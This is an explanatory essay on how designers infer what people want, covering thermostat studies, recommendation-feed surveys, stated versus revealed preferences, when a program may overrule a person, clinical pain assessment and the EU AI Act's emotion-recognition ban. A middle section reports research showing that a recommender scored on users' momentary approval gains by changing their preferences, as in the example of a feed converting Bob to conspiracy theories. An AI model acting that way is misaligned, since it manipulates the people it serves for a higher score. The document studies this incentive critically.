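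Nine people said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said its learning didn't work well. Many of the satisfied owners kept regular hours or rarely changed the temperature, so their settings were easier to learn. The study can't show how common these problems were among all owners. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and most participants were interested in technology. If these participants struggled to understand what the thermostat was learning, other people might have found it even harder.

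### One button as a guide to the rest

A social media company can't interview users about every click. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) used one explicit signal from Twitter users to interpret their other behaviour. Twitter sent people notifications about tweets, and people could press "See less often" on the ones they didn't like. The researchers assumed that nobody who pressed this button valued the notification, and used this assumption to estimate how often people valued the notifications they clicked on, replied to or otherwise engaged with.

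A simplified version of the method uses this formula:

share who did not value it = share who pressed the button / share of dissatisfied people who press it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people who don't value a notification press the button. If 0.2% of the people who replied to a tweet pressed the button, then about 10% of them didn't value the notification (0.2 / 2), and 90% did. If 1.2% of the people who clicked pressed the button, then 60% of them didn't value the notification, so a click looks like a sign that someone didn't value it.

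This is misleading, because people often click to find out what a notification is about before deciding they don't want it. If 4% of dissatisfied people press the button after clicking, then only 30% of those who clicked were dissatisfied (1.2% / 4%), and a click becomes a fairly good sign that someone wanted the notification.

The same thing happened with the real data from millions of users. The researchers assumed that people valued half of all notifications, so a figure below 50% means the action is evidence that the person didn't value the notification.

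| Action | Estimated chance that the person valued it, ignoring the effect of clicking or opening | Estimate that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Clicked on a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The researchers estimated these percentages rather than measuring how many people were satisfied, and the estimates depend on further assumptions, including that nobody valued notifications that Twitter had sent at random. The order of the actions is more informative than the exact figures.

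Even the order needs checking, because the researchers rejected simpler models partly for giving results that looked unreasonable, so it isn't surprising that the final model's results looked reasonable. They list comparison with survey answers as another possible test, but didn't do it. Replies would be a good place to start that comparison, since many may be arguments, as Epstein and colleagues suspected. Someone who enjoys an argument, or is too angry to stop, may never press "See less often", and the method would count that person as satisfied.

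### Surveys inside a video feed

Several companies now use surveys to correct their rankings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short-video feed to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict these ratings, partly from the feed's existing predictions about what each viewer will do. It can then estimate how any viewer would rate any video, including those Meta never asks about. The feed moves videos up slightly if the model predicts high interest, and down if it predicts low interest.

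Meta compared the model with the rule it had previously used to infer people's interests:

| | Old rule | Model trained on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: how often people agreed when it predicted a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched people's interests. A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rule. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of its predicted matches are still wrong.

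Meta then tested the model in the feed with more than 10 million users. By Meta's own figures, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings suggest that people got more videos that interested them. Meta counts the rise in engagement as a success, but it is harder to interpret, because the company introduced the surveys on the grounds that engagement can be a poor guide to what people want.

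The results of such surveys depend on when the company asks. In another Meta study, *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), people saw surveys at random, even after videos they had skipped. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that the people who answer have seen enough to judge. But this leaves out the videos that people disliked so much that they left at once, much as prompts sent only after alerts leave out the cases that a detector misses.

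The results also depend on who answers. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a response, so the company has an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. The people who respond may be unusual. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, dealt with this at TikTok by training a second model to predict how likely each person is to answer, and giving more weight to answers from people who seldom do:

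weight of an answer = 1 / probability that this person would answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that TikTok surveys 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones about a video. Of the keen users, 200 answer and 120 of them like the video. Of the reluctant ones, 50 answer and 15 like it. Of the 250 answers, 135 are positive, or 54%. But each answer from a keen user represents five people and each answer from a reluctant user represents 20, so the corrected figure is (120 × 5 + 15 × 20) / 2,000, or 45%.

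This weighting works only if the people who answer are otherwise like the people with the same weight who don't. If annoyed users close the app without answering, and the model can't identify them beforehand, the corrected figure will still be too high. When TikTok launched its survey model, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These modest improvements don't show how much of the bias the weights removed.

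The choice of question matters too. Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether people would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth people's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. In a 14-day test, a feed that used the question about returning got slightly more visits per user and about 2.6% fewer "not interested" responses.

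This question suits a company that wants people to return. But someone may correctly predict that he will come back to watch more videos, even though he wishes he could stop. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only a short period and don't establish that people benefit in the long run.

### Comparing people who gave the same answers

So far, the designer has used people's statements to check a program's guesses. Statements can also help to explain behaviour, even if people exaggerate.

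Suppose a designer wants to know how much more people would use their heating if it were free. Comparing tenants whose rent includes heating with tenants who pay for it separately could mislead, because people who feel the cold may look for flats with free heating. The comparison would then mix the effect of the price with a difference between the people.

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, propose a way round this kind of problem. In the heating example, the designer would ask all the tenants beforehand how likely they would be to turn on the heating on a cool evening if it were free, and if they had to pay. The designer would then compare tenants who gave the same answers but live in different kinds of flat. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

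| Tenants | Heating on when it is free | Heating on when they pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would be likely to turn it on | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Said they would be unlikely to | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Everyone | 82% | 38% | 44 points |

The last row shows the result if the first group makes up 80% of the tenants with free heating and 20% of those who pay. The simple comparison gives a difference of 44 points, but the price accounts for only 20 of them. The other 24 arise because the first group is more likely to live where heating is free.

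The tenants' predictions don't have to be accurate, because the method uses them only to sort people into groups. The comparison would still work if everyone in the first group had said "100%". However, the answers must capture every hidden difference that affects both where people live and how they use the heating. The researchers also show what to do when the statements and the behaviour come from different people, as they often do, though the method then usually gives a range of possible effects instead of a single figure.

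They applied it to an American survey of older people. In 2016, respondents under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor, and the 2018 survey recorded what happened. Their predictions implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their behaviour suggested a smaller effect, and the combined method gave results close to those from behaviour alone. If the answers captured the relevant differences between people, errors in people's predictions mattered more in this case than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

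### Letting people see and change the guess

Even a well-tested program will be wrong about some people, so they need a way to correct it. Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark a change as an exception that the thermostat should not learn from. The man with the visiting daughter could have done this quickly. But the researchers point out that people don't always know at the time that a change is exceptional, and that it isn't clear when to ask them later.

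Some Nest owners corrected their thermostats without such a feature, but one of them couldn't tell what his edits would do. After a week, he found that his schedule was "all over the map", because he had enjoyed playing with the new thermostat and it had learned from every change. He erased the schedule and limited himself to three changes a day. Later, he deleted some temporary settings that the Nest had memorised, and it stopped learning altogether. He never found out why, and thought it was probably his own fault.

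Showing people more of the program's reasoning may help, but it also gives them more to do. For *In pursuit of thermal comfort*, Vasalou, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) gave 11 British households an AI device that controlled one radiator for three weeks. It learned how each household weighed warmth against the price of energy, and people could inspect and adjust what it had learned. The researchers concluded that people need to keep some control over their heating, but that they had to do a lot of hidden work before they could use the AI. It was also hard to tell whether the AI and its users were working well together. The paper also describes an earlier study in which people particularly liked seeing the daily and monthly cost of each temperature setting. That may be easier to use than a description of the program's model, because it shows people what their choice will do.

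A simpler control is a button that lets people ask directly for what they want. Baker and Hoyt (2016), in *Control for the People*, describe their company's office app, Comfy, which has buttons for "Warm My Space", "Cool My Space" and "I Am Comfy". The first two deliver roughly ten minutes of warmer or cooler air, and the app gradually adjusts the room's usual temperature range to fit people's requests. People benefit immediately from telling the app what they want, so they have a reason to keep doing it.

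However, Comfy lets the temperature vary more in rooms where few people press the buttons. This saves energy in empty rooms, but people may also leave the buttons alone because they don't like to complain. Baker and Hoyt acknowledge that if people stopped using the app, it would gradually heat and cool their rooms less, and might leave them uncomfortable. In their data, people kept using it after the first few months, though somewhat less often.

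There is little evidence that such controls work. Neither the Nest study nor the British one compared similar homes with and without the controls, so they can't show whether the controls made the programs' guesses more accurate. A company could test this by giving an editing screen to a random half of its customers and using random prompts to ask both groups how close their homes were to what they wanted.

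Random prompts can also help a designer interpret how often people use an undo button. Suppose a program makes 100 changes and people undo ten of them. Some of the other 90 may also have been unwelcome. If earlier prompts showed that people undo only a quarter of the changes they dislike, the designer can divide ten by a quarter, as with the "See less often" button, and estimate that about 40 of the 100 changes were unwelcome.

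## Who decides when signs and words conflict, or when a person cannot speak?

A person should usually be able to overrule a program, and an undo button lets them do so. But suppose a man is shivering at home, his heating program offers to warm the room, and he says "leave the heating off". The program has detected the shiver and interpreted his words correctly, so better sensors would not resolve the conflict. Its designer has to decide whether it should act on what the man says, what he chooses, what he would want if he were better informed, or what his health requires.

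There are good arguments for each answer, but each is hard to defend for at least one of three men who might say this. One is saving money, another has dementia and thinks it is July, and the third is sitting in an ice bath that he filled himself.

### Words, choices, knowledge and needs

The case for following the man's words is that it is his home and his body, and he will live with the result. He also knows things that the program can't detect, such as what he can afford. People are often poor at explaining their choices, but "leave the heating off" is a request, not an explanation. If he had to justify the request, he would no longer be in charge of his own heating.

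This suits the saver and the bather, but it leaves the man with dementia in the cold because of a false belief. A person's words can also conflict with each other. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, so an assistant that follows her words still has to choose between the two instructions.

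The man's choices include more than this one refusal. He may have left the heating off all winter, or turned it on whenever a friend came round. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, explains why choices remain a popular guide to what people want despite their well-known faults. Choices reflect each person's circumstances in fine detail, show which priorities people keep when they have to give something up, and can be made by people who aren't eloquent.

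But choices also depend on the options available. In Edelman's example, Janet takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because it is the only way to feed her children. If anything, she would prefer a better situation. Edelman would ask what she was looking for. If she wanted to take responsibility for her family, she would probably have considered many ways of doing that, whereas someone desperate for any wage would have considered few.

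A similar question would help with the saver: if heating were free, would he be glad to stop thinking about it? He would probably say yes if he is short of money, but might still leave it off if he thinks it wrong to burn gas when he owns a jumper. Edelman acknowledges that such interviews demand more introspection than recording choices does, and doesn't claim that they would work at the scale of a recommendation feed.

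The third answer is to follow what the man would want if he knew the facts and had thought about them. This respects his aims without holding him to his mistakes. If he overestimates the price of heating, he would presumably welcome the correction. But a program can attribute almost any wish to an imaginary, better-informed version of him. When he can understand the facts, the program should explain them and ask him again.

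The fourth answer is to protect his health when the harm would be serious. Severe cold can kill him, leaving him no chance to change his mind. It also dulls judgement, so a man who has been in an ice bath for too long may be badly placed to decide when to get out. But many things that people enjoy carry some risk, and a program that protected them from all of it would be very hard to live with.

| What the program follows | Saving money | Dementia, thinks it is July | Ice bath |
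|---|---|---|---|
| His words | Leave the heating off | Leave it off, because of a false belief | Leave him alone |
| His choices | Leave it off, even if he can't afford anything else | Little help, since the same false belief affects what he does | Leave him alone |
| What he would want if informed | Tell him the price and ask again | Probably turn it on | Leave him alone if he knows the risks |
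| His health, if the harm is serious | Act only if the room is dangerously cold | Turn it on if the cold could harm him | Act only if he stays in too long |

The answers mostly agree about the ice bath, and the saver's case is difficult only if his room is dangerously cold. For the man with dementia, a lot depends on whether he can understand this particular decision. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) says bioethicists draw a related line between autonomous preferences and those that arise from coercion or illness. A diagnosis doesn't settle the matter, because a man who gets the month wrong may still be able to say that a blanket itches.

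A reasonable policy is therefore to follow the man's words if he can understand the decision, and to tell him about any mistakes he makes. The program should overrule him only to prevent serious harm, and then by the smallest step that works, such as warming one room or ringing his daughter. This policy is a value judgement too, since people who weigh liberty and safety differently would disagree about when to overrule him.

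### Getting used to the cold

Suppose the saver has lived in cold flats for thirty years and now says he likes 15°C. He isn't lying, and telling him the price of gas won't change his answer. This may be an adaptive preference, a preference formed by coming to accept what one can't change. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, take the idea from Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They point out that a preference that has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment is no better informed than the one it replaced.

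Adaptive preferences can make a program unfair when it has to share something out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landlord has enough fuel to warm one of two flats from 16°C to 18°C. One tenant grew up in warm houses and would rate her flat 2 out of 10 at 16°C and 6 at 18°C. The other has always been cold and would rate his 8 at 16°C and 9 at 18°C. Because he has learned to expect less warmth, heating his flat would add only one point, while heating hers would add four. A program that maximises total satisfaction will therefore heat hers.

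Dismissing every preference that adapts would be insulting, though. Someone who moves to northern Norway may come to love the snow, and there is nothing wrong with that preference. One way to check whether the man is just resigned to the cold is to give him a warm flat free for a month and then ask him again. If he still wants 15°C, that is fairly good evidence that he isn't. If he now wants 20°C, he may have discovered what he was missing, or he may have got used to being warm.

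### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use problems like this to argue against what they call the "preferentist" view, which treats preferences as all that matters. On this view, a utility function can represent what a person values, a rational agent maximises that function, and a well-designed AI system maximises it on the person's behalf.

Their main objection is that preferences come from deeper values. A woman wants the office at 19°C because she values comfort, thrift and getting on with her colleague. If the colleague leaves, her preference may change even though her values haven't. When two of her values conflict, she may have no overall ranking of the options, and a program that scores each option will impose one. Rational choice theory doesn't help here, because it describes how to pursue preferences but doesn't explain which ones are worth having.

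A defender of preferences could reply that these values are just deeper preferences, which a program could learn from people's considered judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this works when people change their minds because they have learned something. They argue that it fails when someone's values themselves change, such as when they take up a new way of life, because neither the old values nor the new ones have to be mistaken. This seems right, but it also raises a problem for their own view, since a program that serves values instead of preferences must still choose between the old and new ones.

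They propose judging an AI system by the standards of its role. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants and doesn't assume that a preference from one setting applies in another. If two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It gives weight to values that may matter more to the person than their latest request, leaves room for those values to change, and respects other people. Preferences still count as evidence of how to do the job well.

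This would change little for a thermostat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as quality against cost when buying groceries. The change matters more for a general assistant that helps someone for years, and some developers already write rules for how such an assistant should behave.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that the results may then depend on how well a society can organise such discussions, which could make existing inequalities worse. For example, a tenants' association that meets on weekday mornings will hear less from tenants who work at those times.

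### When the system changes what people want

A program can cause people's preferences to adapt. If it cools a flat very slowly, the tenant may come to like 17°C, and the program can then record the tenant as satisfied. Carroll and colleagues show why a system that only tries to satisfy people may have an incentive to change what they want.

They describe a person's state of mind at time t, including their preferences and beliefs, with the symbol θ(t). The system scores each thing it does by how the person judges it at the time:

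total score = sum over time of R(what happens at time t, judged from θ(t))

If the system's actions can alter θ, the system can raise the total by making the person easier to please.

In their example, a feed can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want them, so he scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later one +100. Showing him the theories totals 0 after two steps and +100 after three, while leaving him alone scores 0. A feed that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. It can learn to do this without being programmed to manipulate people, because Bob's change of mind is one of the effects it can exploit.

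Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the original one. If changing the person earns the system a higher average score in the long run, changing them is the best plan for any system that looks far enough ahead. Making systems plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait gets clicks at once and harms people's trust later.

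They then compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count:

| Judgement that the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any persuasion counts as a success if it works |
| The person's at the start | The system may stop people from changing their minds |
| The one the person would have reached without the system | The system can't help people do better than that |
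| The person's at each moment, with a ban on influencing it | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's about the next step only | Clickbait can still win |
| One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every one that the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Relying on the person's starting judgement can also fail when that judgement later changes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant will go on encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

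The last row of the table is their own proposal. It allows a plan only if the person, in every possible state of mind, would consider it at least as good as having no system. This permits some influence, which is important because people use teaching and therapy software in order to change. But it rejects a plan that the person would consider worse in even one of those states, and in Bob's case the only plan left is to do nothing.

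These small invented examples show that the incentive can exist, but not how often real systems act on it. Kanwal and Tran cite some evidence that platforms affect people. In one experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who left Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. Neither result shows that an algorithm learned to change people because doing so raised its score.

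Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is unavoidable, so designers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose five constraints:

- The system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
- People should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- The system should not move people's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
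- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

The third constraint compares what a person wants at each moment with what they would have wanted under some baseline, such as no system or a human tutor. It limits both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each moment to control how fast a person's wants change, but their formula limits how far those wants can be from the baseline. If the limit were one degree, a heating program could shift a household's favourite temperature by one degree overnight, but not by 1.1 degrees over ten years.

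The constraints also depend on each other. A system could satisfy the second one by persuading people to approve, so it is worth little unless another constraint limits persuasion. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their baseline is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because helping that person may require a big change. They leave open how to measure the gaps and where to set the limits, and they don't test the constraints on people. For now, their proposal is most useful as a list of what a company should measure before it claims its users are satisfied.

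### When a person cannot say

Some people can't give an answer for a program to follow or overrule. Doctors and nurses regularly face this with patients who may be in pain, and they commonly work through these steps:

1. Ask the patient, if there is any chance of an answer. Many people who can't hold a conversation can still nod, point or squeeze a hand.
2. Look for likely causes, such as a recent operation, a pressure sore or a full bladder.
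3. Watch what the patient does, especially when someone moves them. They may grimace, moan, guard a limb or stop eating.
4. Ask people who know the patient well what has changed.
5. If pain still seems likely, try a treatment and see whether the patient improves.

The patient's report comes first because only the patient can feel the pain. The other steps make up for each other's weaknesses. A grimace can mean pain, fear or a bad taste, but it is more likely to mean pain in someone with a broken hip. A daughter may know that her father hums when he is uncomfortable, which no general list of signs would include. But she may be wrong, particularly if his suffering distresses her.

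A trial of treatment is informative because it tests a prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse thinks there is a 50% chance that pain is making a patient restless. He would settle after a painkiller 70% of the time if pain is the cause and 30% of the time if it isn't, perhaps because the drug makes him drowsy. If he settles, the probability that pain is the cause rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%. If he doesn't, it falls to 30%, so pain could still be the cause and he may need a different drug.

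If he becomes restless again as the drug wears off and settles after the next dose, the probability rises to about 84%, assuming the two trials are independent. They may not be, because a drug that made him drowsy once will probably do so again. It would help if whoever judged his restlessness didn't know when he had taken the drug.

A carer's reading of a patient's signs can be tested by reading the same signs in patients who can still speak and comparing the result with what they say. This is a better test than agreement between two nurses, who may both misread the same grimace. But the signs may be less reliable for the patients who need them most, because someone with advanced dementia may show pain differently. For those patients, the best evidence is whether treating the suspected cause brings the improvement the carer predicted, and whether people who know the patient recognise that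 improvement.

Sensors could help with the third step. Hindustan Times' *When patients can't speak, AI must learn to listen*, an opinion piece by the head of a technology company, proposes wearables that compare each patient's readings with that patient's own normal. It acknowledges that heart rate alone is a poor sign of pain, but reports no trial of the wearables it recommends. An alarm from such a wearable could reasonably prompt a nurse to check on the patient, but would be a poor reason to give or withhold a drug.

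The same steps work for a shivering patient. A nurse can ask whether he is cold, take his temperature, feel for a draught and ask his family. If she is still unsure, she can put a blanket over him and see whether he relaxes or pushes it off.

### What European law allows

A nurse reads a patient's face to help him, but an employer may read a worker's for other reasons. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. Freshfields, a law firm, says the ban is mainly meant to prevent intrusive and discriminatory treatment where one side has power over the other.

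The ban applies to employers who use such a system and companies that sell one, and it covers virtual workplaces, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. The examples below come from summaries of them in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) and Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

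| The ban covers | The ban does not cover |
|---|---|
| A call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice | A call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice |
| Emotion recognition in job interviews | Software that infers emotions from written text |
| A system that detects burnout or depression in staff | A system that detects a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents |
| Concluding that a worker is happy | Detecting that a worker is smiling |

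As the burnout example shows, the Commission reads the ban's medical exception narrowly, and an employer can't rely on it just by saying it cares about its staff's wellbeing. The rules are more lenient about text, so an employer who analysed workers' emails for signs of anger would fall outside this ban, although the emails might reveal more than the workers' faces.

Pain and fatigue fall outside the ban because the Act classes them as physical states, not emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* lists anger, shame and satisfaction among the Act's examples of emotions. Being cold seems closer to fatigue than to anger, so an office program that infers from a woman's shiver that she is cold is probably outside the ban. A program that infers from her face that she is dissatisfied with the office may fall under it. Freshfields notes that the Commission also applies the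 ban to inferred intentions, so the ban could also cover a program that infers what she plans to do about the cold. These are guesses about an untested case, and only the EU's courts can give a binding answer.

Where the Act permits emotion recognition, organisations that use it must tell the people they analyse. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says they must do so by the time those people first encounter the system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act on 27 July but did not postpone this duty, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. According to the Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the amendments delayed only one transparency duty, the labelling of AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market.

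The amendments postponed the stricter rules for "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027. These systems include the emotion recognition the Act still permits. Until then, a shop that analyses its customers' faces must tell them, but it doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that telling people about a prohibited system doesn't make it lawful, so an employer can't avoid the ban by informing staff.
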